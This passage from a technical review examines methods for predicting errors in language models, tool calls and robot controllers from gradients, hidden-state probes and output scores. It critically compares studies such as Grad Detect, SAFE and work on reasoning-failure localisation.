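The matrix J_k describes how each logit would respond to a small change in the layer's output. Two photographs can produce the same confidence and equally large hidden states but different values of J_k, if the logits are more sensitive to changes in the layer's output for one photograph than for the other.

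Even so, every layer's gradient contains the factor p − y. When confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the sum of the absolute values in p − y falls from 0.2 to 0.002. This makes every layer's gradient about a hundred times smaller, unless J_k is much larger. Gradient norms therefore tend to miss confident errors, just as confidence does.

Using the direction of the gradient avoids this problem. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by dividing their dot product by both of their lengths, so shrinking a gradient a hundredfold makes no difference. In the last layer, the similarity between the gradients of two inputs splits into two factors, just as the norm did:

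cos(G₁, G₂) = cos(p₁ − y₁, p₂ − y₂) × cos(h₁, h₂)

If the output vectors have a similarity of 0.9 and the hidden states 0.5, the gradients have a similarity of 0.45. Comparing the gradients' directions uses every number in h rather than only its overall size. But a correctness probe on h also uses every number, so the direction of the last layer's gradient is another way to read the hidden state and adds no new information.

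The formula is more complicated in the lower layers of convolutional networks and language models, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image or text. The gradient there is a sum of outer products, one per position. This sum usually doesn't split into two factors, so lower-layer gradients and the gradient's direction can both carry information beyond confidence and the size of h. By the data-processing inequality, the backward pass still can't add information to what the input and the answer contain. It can at most make that information easier for a small meta-model to use.

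### Gradient directions in language models

Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, use gradient directions to predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. They compute the loss for fixed replies that have nothing to do with the model's actual answer:

1. Append "Sure" or "Unfortunately" to the question and compute the loss on that reply alone.
2. In each layer, take the gradient for one weight matrix, the down-projection, which returns the result of the layer's feed-forward part to the hidden state.
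3. Using questions with known outcomes, average these gradients separately for correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. This gives each layer a reference direction for each outcome.
4. For a new question, compute the cosine similarity between its gradient and the references in each layer.
5. Give the similarities from all the layers to a small transformer, which predicts the outcome.

Kamat and colleagues tested eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They balanced the data to include equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The AUROC for telling the two apart was between 0.78 and 0.86. The table shows the range across the eleven models on TriviaQA.

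| Error predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.73–0.79 |
| Neural network on the last layer's hidden state | 0.69–0.77 |
| Semantic entropy (how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning) | 0.74–0.81 |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | 0.80–0.85 |
| Grad Detect, all layers | 0.81–0.86 |

With all layers, Grad Detect beat confidence by 0.07 or 0.08 for every model, and semantic entropy by 0.05 to 0.07. These gains were much more consistent than those seen with image classifiers. It also beat the hidden-state probe by 0.09 to 0.14, which Kamat and colleagues take as evidence that gradients contain information that hidden states lack.

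The probe was a weak baseline, though. It used only the last layer, which can be a poor choice, as Azaria and Mitchell found for Llama 2. Kamat and colleagues write that their probe beat every output-based method, but their table shows it below plain confidence for all eleven models. A fair comparison would use validation data to choose the probe's layer, or give the probe every layer, as Grad Detect has. Until someone runs that comparison, the gain could come from the gradients or from using more of the network.

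The evaluation has other weaknesses. The table gives each model's best result among several combinations of reply and reference, though the combinations differed by less than two percentage points in accuracy. Kamat and colleagues also say they divided the questions equally between references and training, but do not explain how they set aside questions for testing.

The choice of reply made little difference, which suggests that the useful signal comes from the question rather than from any leaning towards "Sure" or "Unfortunately". The gradient doesn't depend on the answer the model gives, so Grad Detect, like a probe applied before the answer, can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A classifier on the words of the question, like the one Lugoloobi and colleagues used, would therefore have been a useful baseline.

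Kamat and colleagues also removed layers to find where the signal lies. For the smallest Qwen model, accuracy was 75.0% with all layers, 74.2% with the last five and 72.8% with the first five. They conclude that the last five layers hold over 97% of the signal. But guessing would give 50%, and the first five layers keep 91% of the improvement over guessing, compared with 97% for the last five, so the layers' signals largely overlap. The result doesn't show that the early layers can predict errors on their own, because their gradients include δ_k, which depends on all the layers above.

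Accuracy was similar across the four sets of questions. Simpler gradient features seem less stable. *CrossHallu* (2026) used the largest and smallest gradients as features, and the largest was generally better at separating false answers from correct ones. On one version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the separation was only moderate and depended heavily on the model.

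### Testing gradients on confident errors

Gradients would be most useful for detecting errors that the output doesn't reveal. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) call these "stubborn hallucinations", meaning false answers that a model gives confidently and repeats when asked again. They propose that a model learns well-supported facts from many contexts, so small changes to its weights barely affect its loss on them. In their account, it memorises stubborn errors from a few examples, so similar changes raise the loss steeply.

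To measure this steepness cheaply, they add random noise to the question's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens at the input. They compute the gradient of the last transformer block with and without noise, taking the model's own answer as the label. The loss covers only the key name in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan", because ordinary words like "was" would dilute the signal. The error score is

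S = ‖g_clean‖₂ × (1 − cos(g_clean, g_noisy))

If the clean gradient has a norm of 12 and its cosine similarity to the noisy gradient is 0.5, the score is 6. If the similarity is 0.95, the score is 0.6. Unlike Grad Detect, this score requires no training and uses the answer the model gave.

For the main test, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions on which the answers agreed in meaning. Each method then had to distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones. The table shows the AUROC of the gradient score and of the best competing scores, which were based on either outputs or hidden states and required no training.

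| Model and questions | Gradient score | Best output-based score | Best hidden-state score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.680 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.622 | 0.600 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.675 | 0.582 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.695 | 0.687 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.664 | 0.609 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.761 | 0.757 |

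The gradient score was the best in all six cases, by about 0.12 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and by between 0.005 and 0.03 elsewhere. Even the larger scores miss many confident errors.

These results may depend on how Liew and colleagues graded the answers. For the table, they counted an answer as correct if it scored high enough on a measure of how similar its meaning was to the reference answer's. In a broader test that also included inconsistent answers, the gradient score came first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset with this grading, but in only six when they graded by shared words. On SQuAD with Llama-3-8B, the gradient score fell from 0.10 ahead of the best competitor to 0.03 behind. They attribute the difference to word-based grading marking valid paraphrases as wrong. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the test on consistent answers with word-based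 grading or human judges.

Two baselines are missing. One is a trained correctness probe, which could use the same hidden states and might do much better than the untrained hidden-state scores. The other is the model's probability for the key name. Restricting the loss to the name raised the gradient score by as much as 0.08, and restricting the confidence measure to the name might help similarly. Confidence can still vary within the selected questions, because five answers can agree without having the same probability.

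Differences in confidence could also account for the evidence on steepness. Liew and colleagues measured steepness directly for 50 correct answers and 50 stubborn errors, all with a probability above 80%. They used the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. This eigenvalue was on average 2.5 times as large for the errors as for the correct answers, and its correlation with the gradient score was 0.86.

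But steepness depends on confidence. Consider only the output matrix, and suppose there are two possible tokens. The largest eigenvalue is then

λ = 2p(1 − p) ‖h‖₂²

For hidden states of equal size, lowering p from 0.95 to 0.85 makes λ 2.7 times as large. If the stubborn errors were somewhat less confident than the correct answers, the loss would be steeper around them even if the model had learned both in the same way. Comparing right and wrong answers with the same probability would show whether confidence alone explains the difference.

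The theory also assumes that the noise is small, but at the default setting it is 8 to 47 times as large as the embeddings. With noise a hundred times smaller, the AUROC was higher in all six cases that Liew and colleagues tried. They also tried adding "Please answer this:" to the question instead of adding noise. The published scores for this variant match those for the default noise to four decimal places in all six cases, so one set is probably a mistake.

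Their comparison of layers is the best evidence that the gradients of lower layers add information. Averaged over three models and four datasets, the AUROC was 0.62 with the gradient of the output matrix, 0.75 with that of a block in the middle of the network and 0.81 with that of the last block. For unfamiliar images, by contrast, the output layer did best. The gradient of a whole block depends on more than confidence and the size of h, so it could hold signals that the output matrix's gradient lacks. However, none of the experiments tested the two factors of S separately, so the gain could come from the size of the gradient, its change under noise, or both.

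### The cost of the backward pass

The last layer's gradient costs almost nothing, because the network has already computed h and the probabilities. Gradients for lower layers require a backward pass and access to the model's weights. Kamat and colleagues timed their method on a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Method | Time per question |
|---|---|
| One forward pass | 45 ms |
| With confidence | 47 ms |
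| With Grad Detect, last five layers | 68 ms |
| With Grad Detect, all layers | 92 ms |
| With semantic entropy, ten answers | 450 ms |

These times are based on one forward pass per answer, but a language model needs a forward pass for every token it writes. For long answers, one backward pass therefore adds a smaller fraction of the time, and sampling ten answers takes much longer than 450 ms.

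Kamat and colleagues report that the preparation takes two to four hours for 1,000 questions, or 7 to 14 seconds each, and they don't explain why this is so much slower than the 92 ms in their table. The references also take up a lot of memory. Each one has one number for every weight it covers, so references for correct answers, wrong answers and refusals need three times as many numbers as all the down-projection matrices together.

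Liew and colleagues' method needs two forward and two backward passes, but computes gradients only for the last block. On TriviaQA it took 2.1 to 2.5 times as long as the output-based scores, and for Llama-2-7B it raised peak memory use from 14.0 to 15.6 gigabytes. The hidden-state scores they tested took about ten times as long as the gradient score. Once trained, a linear correctness probe would take far less computation than any of these, since it needs no extra pass through the model.

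## Predicting errors during multi-step reasoning, tool use and robot control

The error predictors described so far give each answer a single score. But a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and a robot may make hundreds of small movements before it drops a cup. A probe can give an error score at every step, but researchers usually know only whether the whole sequence succeeded.

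The simplest solution is to copy the final label to every step. If a sign error in the seventh step of a ten-step calculation makes the answer wrong, the first six steps also get the label "wrong", although they contain no mistake. A probe trained on such labels learns to estimate how likely the sequence is to fail, given what has happened so far. That estimate can be accurate without showing which step caused the failure.

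To prevent an error, a warning must also come early enough. Software can block a faulty command if the warning comes before the command runs, but a warning that a robot has already dropped a cup comes too late to prevent the drop.

### Stopping at a correct intermediate answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try another route. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used these intermediate answers to get several labels from one problem:

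1. They split the model's reasoning into chunks, starting a new one wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check".
2. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each chunk that had one and compared it with the true answer.
3. They merged each chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one.
4. They stored the last-layer hidden state at the last token of each chunk and trained a small correctness probe on it. In many cases a linear probe was enough.

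For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84 on new problems from three mathematics datasets and 0.67 on new logic puzzles. A probe trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, reached 0.80 on the harder MATH problems but only 0.56 on the puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. But about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would be nearly as accurate as the best probe. The AUROC also rose towards the end of the chunk.

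They then used the probe to stop the model's reasoning early. The probe estimates the probability that each intermediate answer is right, and the model stops if the estimate exceeds a threshold. On MATH, the model got 88.6% of the problems right without early stopping. A threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and a threshold of 0.85 gave 88.2% accuracy with 24% fewer.

The experiment compared the probe only with a rule that stops after a fixed number of intermediate answers. For a similar number of tokens, this rule got about 82.5% of the problems right, compared with 87.4% for the probe. But the rule takes no account of the problem. A better test would include a rule that stops when two successive answers agree, or when the model gives its answer a high probability. Both of these rules need only the model's output, so the experiment doesn't show that stopping early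 requires hidden states. It also used complete solutions that the researchers had divided into chunks with Gemini's help, while a working system would have to recognise intermediate answers as they appear.

### Finding the step where a solution fails

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, asked at which step a wrong solution becomes impossible to rescue. They collected 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and divided each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. For every wrong solution, they restarted the model from many points, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and recorded the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

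Let p_t be that share after step t, and let V_t be the highest share from step t onward. The failing step is the first where V_t is at most 0.1. Suppose the shares after steps 0 to 5 are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0 and 0, where step 0 is the problem before any reasoning. The failing step is step 4. Although the share drops to 0.25 at step 2, V_2 is 0.5 because the share recovers to 0.5 at step 3.

For the 8B model, 53% of the wrong solutions were unrecoverable from the start, and 38% became unrecoverable partway through. The other 9% were near misses, which the model could still have corrected at the last point tested.

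A probe trained on copied final labels predicted whether a solution would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only eleven text features, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, so the hidden states gave a small advantage in predicting failure overall. At a threshold of 0.5, the 8B probe missed 47% of the near misses but 81% of the solutions that failed partway through. A probe trained on the continuation shares tended to rank these two groups in the opposite order, so the pattern depends on how the probe is trained.

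To find the failing step, Subhnil and colleagues compared several probes with a rule that uses only the length of the solution. For a solution with L steps, the length rule predicts

t = round(f(L − 1))

where f is a single fraction fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75 and 21 steps, it predicts step 15. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the failing step, so here any failing step from 13 to 17 would do. In the table, two numbers in a cell are for two versions of the probe.

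| Base model and training target | Hit rate, probe | Hit rate, length rule | Runs in which the probe won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, the failing step itself | 0.463, 0.452 | 0.469 | 0 of 10 |
| 4B, continuation shares | 0.364, 0.340 | 0.481 | 0 of 10 |
| 4B, final labels | 0.304, 0.342 | 0.481 | 0 of 10 |
| 8B, continuation shares | 0.429, 0.405 | 0.503 | 0 of 10 |

For the 4B model, the probes trained on continuation shares and on final labels did much worse than the length rule in all 20 of their runs. The probe trained on the failing step came close to the length rule's performance but never exceeded it.

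The length rule is strong mainly because solutions tend to fail late. The median failing step came 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. The window for a hit is also wide. The models could write about 16,000 tokens, so a solution has at most about 40 steps, and five steps are a large part of a shorter solution. The definition of the failing step probably also makes it later. One lucky success in eight continuations gives a share of 0.125, which is above the cutoff, so a single success at a late point makes all the earlier steps count as recoverable.

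The hidden states may still contain some information about the failing step. The probe trained on that step and the length rule disagreed about whether a solution was a hit in roughly a third of cases. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 0.026 with one version of the training, though the 95% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.050. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that labels based on so few continuations were too noisy for the probes to do better. A technical fault also made the software often read hidden states too early in the text. For about half of the solutions, the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one.

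This result is compatible with the one on intermediate answers. Zhang and colleagues' probe estimates whether the current answer is right, which may be quite easy once the model has written it. Which step counts as the failing one depends on what the model could still do from each point, which Subhnil and colleagues had to measure by restarting the model many times.

### Classifying a graph of the model's computation

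Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for faulty steps in the way parts of the model influence one another, rather than in a single hidden state. Their method, which they applied to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, has four stages:

1. Replace each feed-forward part of the model with a transcoder, a trained substitute that does roughly the same calculation using 131,072 possible features, only 128 of them active at a time. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication.
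2. At the last token of a reasoning step, trace influence backwards from the output. This gives a graph whose nodes are input tokens, active features and possible output tokens, and whose edges show how strongly one node affects another.
3. Keep the part of the graph that accounts for about 80% of the influence, and summarise it in a fixed list of numbers. These include the number of active features in each layer, the strength of their activations and the density of the connections, as well as the top token's probability and the entropy.
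4. Use gradient boosting to predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues used a larger language model to label each step as right or wrong. For the artificial logic and arithmetic problems, the label also had to match the result of a program's check. They discarded every step after the first mistake, because a correct calculation based on a wrong number is hard to label.

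The paper calls scores from the output probabilities "black-box", scores from hidden states "gray-box" and its own method "white-box". The table gives the AUROC for finding wrong steps.

| Error predictor | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best black-box score | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Best gray-box score | 0.536 | 0.694 | 0.565 |
| Graph classifier, trained on the same task | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
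| Graph classifier, trained on one other task | 0.458–0.616 | 0.551–0.696 | 0.444–0.570 |
| Graph classifier, trained on all three tasks | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

The graph classifier clearly performed best on all three tasks when its training data included the task being tested. When trained on a different task, it usually did worse than the best black-box score, and sometimes worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different patterns in different kinds of reasoning.

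The baselines were weak, however. The black-box scores, such as the top token's probability, were single numbers with no training on recorded errors. The correctness probes did only slightly better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.56. For two of the three tasks, the layer chosen for the linear probe was layer 0, which holds the token embeddings before the model has processed them. The probes may have done poorly because only 0.2% of the logic steps and 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong.

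The graph features included two ordinary output measures, the top token's probability and the entropy. These don't explain the whole advantage, since removing the group of features that contained them lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.896. A classifier trained on output statistics would still have been a fairer baseline.

Zhao and colleagues also built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being classified. The AUROC fell to 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.687 on logic but stayed at 0.70 on GSM8K. The classifier may therefore be detecting situations in which an error is likely on GSM8K's word problems, rather than a calculation going wrong.

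There is some evidence that the features in the graph affect the errors. In one arithmetic problem, the model multiplied before it had finished the sum in brackets. When Zhao and colleagues set an unusually active feature associated with multiplication to zero, the model did the steps in the right order. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature. Two selected examples don't show how often such changes work. Zhao and colleagues also say their method takes too much computation for routine checking.

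Subhnil and colleagues also got better results from transcoder features than from raw hidden states when distinguishing between problems the 8B model could not solve from the start and problems on which it failed partway. The AUROC was 0.72 with transcoder features, 0.65 with hidden states from the same layers and 0.67 with the best baseline that used neither. This classifier needs a complete solution already known to be wrong, so it can't be used to warn of errors.

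### Catching a faulty tool call before it runs

A language model uses outside software by writing a tool call, which names a function and supplies its arguments, such as a city and a date for a weather service. Tool calls are well suited to error prediction because the system can check each call before executing it.

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, ran 18 models on 750 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They stored the hidden state at the last token of each call from every fifth layer, and trained a separate linear probe on each of those layers to predict correctness. They left the least accurate models out of the analysis.

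The probe's AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers for most models. It was highest in the middle to late layers and averaged about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. The baseline was perplexity, which is low when the model gives a high average log probability to the tokens of the call. Perplexity averaged an AUROC of 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the 70B models, so the probe's advantage was much smaller for the large ones. Yeats and colleagues did not test the probability of the least likely token, which might reveal a single doubtful argument better than an average does.

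These results are hard to interpret because much of the probes' success on the leaderboard could come from recognising the programming language. Most models got around 90% or more of the Python calls right but only about 55% to 75% of the Java and JavaScript ones. Qwen3-8B made 59 of its 84 errors on the 150 Java and JavaScript tasks. Predicting this model's errors only from whether the task was in Python would give an AUROC of about 0.78.

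A second dataset, Glaive, gives stronger evidence because all of its roughly 35,000 calls are in Python. For five models with about 8 billion parameters, the probes had AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.98. When Yeats and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, using only calls with a wrong argument value, the best AUROCs were 0.70 to 0.75.

Ordinary software can catch some errors, such as a tool call that doesn't parse or an argument of the wrong type. A probe is more useful for catching plausible but wrong values and unnecessary calls. On Glaive, wrong values were only slightly harder to detect than errors in general.

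Yeats and colleagues also tested probes on kinds of error missing from their training data. They trained some probes on wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors, and tested them on unnecessary calls, invented names and type errors. They then swapped the two groups. Probes on many models had AUROCs above 0.75, and those on large models did better than those on small ones. Yeats and colleagues see this as evidence of a general signal of incorrectness. But these tests used the leaderboard tasks, so a probe that recognised Java could also do well if both groups of errors were common in the Java tasks.

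Catching most errors would also cause many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 90% of wrong calls, probes on the later layers of 70B models flagged about 34% of the correct calls, and probes on the smaller models flagged 50% to 60%. If a 70B model made 1,000 calls and 100 were wrong, the probe would catch 90 of the wrong calls but also flag about 306 correct ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right.

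### Raising an alarm while a robot is working

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current position into a short series of movements. The robot carries out some of them, and the model then plans again from new images.

*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for such models. Each time the model plans, the detector takes hidden states from the last layer and combines them into one vector, e_t. In one version, a small neural network g gives each vector a value, σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and the detector adds up these numbers over time:

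s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

If the first five numbers are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the failure score is their running total, which rises from 0.1 to 2.0. A second version uses an LSTM, a network that carries information from one timestep to the next, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Both versions learn from each attempt's final label, copied to its timesteps, so nobody has to mark when an attempt went wrong.

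A fixed alarm threshold would suit the first version badly, because its score can only grow, even when the robot is doing well. SAFE therefore uses a threshold that changes over time:

δ_t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the average score at time t in a set of successful attempts, and h_t is a margin based on how much those scores vary. Conformal prediction sets the margin for a chosen false-alarm rate α. With α = 0.1, a new successful attempt has at least a 90% chance of staying below the threshold throughout.

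This guarantee holds only if the new attempts resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The researchers set the threshold on tasks from training but tested it on new tasks, where the attempts may differ. On three of the five benchmarks, the false-alarm rate was higher than α.

The table shows the AUROC on new tasks in simulation. OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 are vision-language-action models, and LIBERO and SimplerEnv are sets of simulated tasks. The output-based scores measure, for example, how much ten sampled movements differ or how well successive plans agree.

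| Model and tasks | Best output-based score | Best other hidden-state score | SAFE, running total | SAFE, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.654 | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.853 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.845 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.733 | 0.711 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.737 | 0.747 | 0.848 | 0.801 |

On SimplerEnv, SAFE's running total beat the best output-based score by 0.11. It also scored higher with OpenVLA, but the best output-based score was higher in the other two cases. No competing method was consistently good. Averaged over the four cases, SAFE scored 0.78 with the running total and 0.77 with the LSTM. The best competitor, which scored 0.74, also used hidden states, comparing each one with stored examples from successes and failures. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per plan, while sampling ten plans instead of one took 1.5 times as long with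 π0 and 2.2 times as long with π0-FAST.

Elapsed time could have confounded the LIBERO results, much as length does in reasoning. The simulator stops when the robot succeeds but lets a failing robot continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted timesteps would separate failures from successes perfectly. The researchers avoided this by scoring all attempts at a task at the same timestep, when the shortest attempt ended.

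Results on a real robot arm were much weaker. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. On new tasks, SAFE was still the best detector, but none had an AUROC above 0.64. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

The evidence on early warning is also limited. *SAFE* plots accuracy against the average time of the alarm and compares this with when people judged that the robot had failed or needed help. It concludes that the detector can be accurate early in an attempt, potentially before the failure. But in its examples from the real robot, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip. Such an alarm can stop the robot from continuing a failed attempt, but it doesn't prevent the original mistake.

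Several papers build on this work. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds training examples with altered scenes and instructions, and reports more reliable detection than SAFE when conditions change. Its detector can also learn in simulation and use real attempts only to set the threshold. This worked better than training on real attempts, which is more expensive. *VLA-Scope* (2026) combines hidden states with measurements of the robot's movements in one logistic regression, so their contributions can be separated. It also describes ActProbe, a trained detector that relies on the size and consistency of the movements and so offers an output-based alternative to compare against. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) tries to break the failure signal into individual features that people can link to events such as a missed grasp.

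## How much hidden states add to a strong predictor built on outputs

A high AUROC for a probe alone doesn't show that a meta-model needs hidden states, because the output may carry the same information. Suppose a probe and the model's confidence each reach an AUROC of 0.85. A meta-model that uses both still scores 0.85 if they rank the answers in the same order, but it can score higher if they miss different errors. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the two together.

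Chen and colleagues ran such a test on image classifiers. Most of the language-model experiments compared a probe with one or two simple output scores, but Li and colleagues measured what hidden states add to a much fuller baseline.

### Five kinds of output-side information in one baseline

Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on their two cybersecurity tasks, writing catalogue identifiers and answering multiple-choice questions. They divided the output-side information into five blocks.

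| Block | Identifier task | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | The identifiers in the response | The chosen letter |
| Surface form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths and word overlap |
| Text | The full response | The text of the chosen option |
| Generation and sampling | Token probabilities, agreement between repeated responses, stated confidence | Probabilities of the four letters, agreement between repeated responses |
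| Prompt | The prompt | The question and all options |

They then built two predictors:

1. For each block, they fitted a logistic regression that turns the block into one error score.
2. They fitted a second-level logistic regression on the five scores. This is the baseline, S*.
3. They fitted another logistic regression on a hidden state H, taken 70% of the way through the network's layers. For identifiers they averaged the state over the identifier tokens, and for multiple choice they used the state at the answer letter.
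4. They refitted the second-level regression with the hidden-state score as a sixth input. This is S* + H.

The conditional gain is the difference in AUROC:

Δ_H = AUROC(S* + H) − AUROC(S*)

Both predictors use the same five output scores, so any difference between their results must come from the sixth input. The second-level regression is trained on scores for responses that were not used to train the first-level regressions, which keeps it from giving too much weight to a block that merely overfits. Li and colleagues also chose the layer in advance, so the gain isn't inflated by a search for the best one.

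| Model and task | Outputs only | Hidden state only | Both | Conditional gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

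Hidden states helped in all four cases, but their score when used alone is a poor guide to how much they add. They scored highest alone on the identifier task, where they added the least. Li and colleagues turned each of Qwen's identifiers into a separate statement that the identifier exists and probed the hidden state of that statement. This raised the hidden-state score from 0.944 to 0.978, but the conditional gain only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

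### The ceiling on the identifier task

A baseline of 0.9889 leaves at most 0.0111 to gain. As a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, the gain from adding hidden states is 14% for both models on identifiers, and 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice. The gains on the two tasks look much more similar on this scale, though a perfect score may be impossible for any predictor.

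The baseline is so strong because the identifiers are almost enough to predict the label. A regression on the identifiers alone scored 0.9826 for Qwen. Qwen's 8,664 responses contain fewer than 900 different identifiers, and the same ones appear in the training and test data, so a predictor can memorise which are fabricated. In practice nobody would need a meta-model for this, since looking up an identifier in the catalogue shows whether it exists.

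In one variant, Li and colleagues split the identifiers into five groups and tested on one group at a time, using labels and hidden states that concerned only that group. The baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.0285, or 15% of the remaining distance to 1. They treat this as a different prediction task, not a measure of how well the method generalises. Still, it suggests that the tiny gain in the main test reflects the task more than the hidden states.

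### How a weak baseline inflates the gain

Li and colleagues also removed the generation and sampling block from both predictors. On multiple choice, this is what happened:

| Model and baseline | Outputs only | Both | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all five blocks | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Qwen, without generation and sampling | 0.568 | 0.825 | 0.257 |
| Llama, all five blocks | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
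| Llama, without generation and sampling | 0.560 | 0.782 | 0.222 |

For Qwen, the gain from adding hidden states became nine times as large, even though the combined predictor got worse. A paper that reported only the gain would make the worse predictor look like stronger evidence that hidden states help.

For Qwen on multiple choice, the generation and sampling block alone had an AUROC of 0.826, slightly higher than the baseline that combined all five blocks. The other four blocks were nearly useless, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.58. The hidden state's advantage is 0.023 over the generation and sampling block, compared with 0.029 over the combined baseline.

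Leaving response text out of the baseline can also inflate the gain from hidden states. Qwen usually answered with a single letter, but Llama wrote an explanation, typically about 900 characters long, and the baseline at first included only the text of the chosen option. Adding the full response raised Llama's baseline from 0.7465 to 0.7689, but raised the combined predictor only from 0.8061 to 0.8075. The conditional gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 (interval 0.026 to 0.052), so about a third of the original gain had come from information in the response text.

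The remaining gain could shrink with a stronger baseline. The text blocks only count words and short character sequences, and a stronger method, such as another language model, might extract more from the same text. The baseline also lacks semantic entropy. The gain could also grow, because the probe used a single layer, and a different layer or several layers together might add more. A more flexible probe would not necessarily increase the gain. With a small neural network in place of logistic regression, Qwen's gain on multiple choice was 0.0045, and its interval included zero.

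The experiment covers one subject area and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, both compressed to 8-bit weights. A software bug dropped some invalid token probabilities for Qwen. With the bug fixed, Qwen's gains were 0.0028 on identifiers and 0.0273 on multiple choice, so the bug doesn't explain the results.

How much hidden states add may depend on the model. Kazei compared probes with predictors based on the question alone. On 784 factual questions, using the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B improved accuracy at predicting whether its answers were correct by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between test folds. For Llama 3.2 3B, the improvement was 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions, two to six times Qwen's improvement on the same sets. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because using a larger Qwen model changed the result by less than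 two points. However, Kazei's baselines did not include the answer or its probabilities, so it is unclear how much of Llama's advantage would remain in a comparison like the one by Li and colleagues.

### An early side-by-side test

Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, compared four signals on the same answers. They used six models with 7 to 40 billion parameters and four sets of questions: general trivia, capitals, company founders and places of birth. An answer counted as wrong if it did not contain the reference answer. They checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with this rule on 98 of them.

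Each signal comes from the point where the model produces its first token, and a separate small neural network was trained on each. The averages below cover all 24 combinations of model and question set.

| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attributions (how much each word of the question contributed to the first token) | 0.48 |
| Output probabilities over the whole vocabulary | 0.65 |
| Self-attention in the last layer | 0.71 |
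| Fully connected activations in the last layer | 0.73 |

The activations predicted errors better than the output probabilities did in 23 of the 24 cases. But the probabilities were a weak baseline, because they came from the first token, which was a line break in 96% of the responses. Those probabilities are of little use for predicting whether the network will name the right city, since the answer comes later. Snyder and colleagues report that averaging over all the tokens made no meaningful difference, but an average can dilute the signal from the one word that matters.

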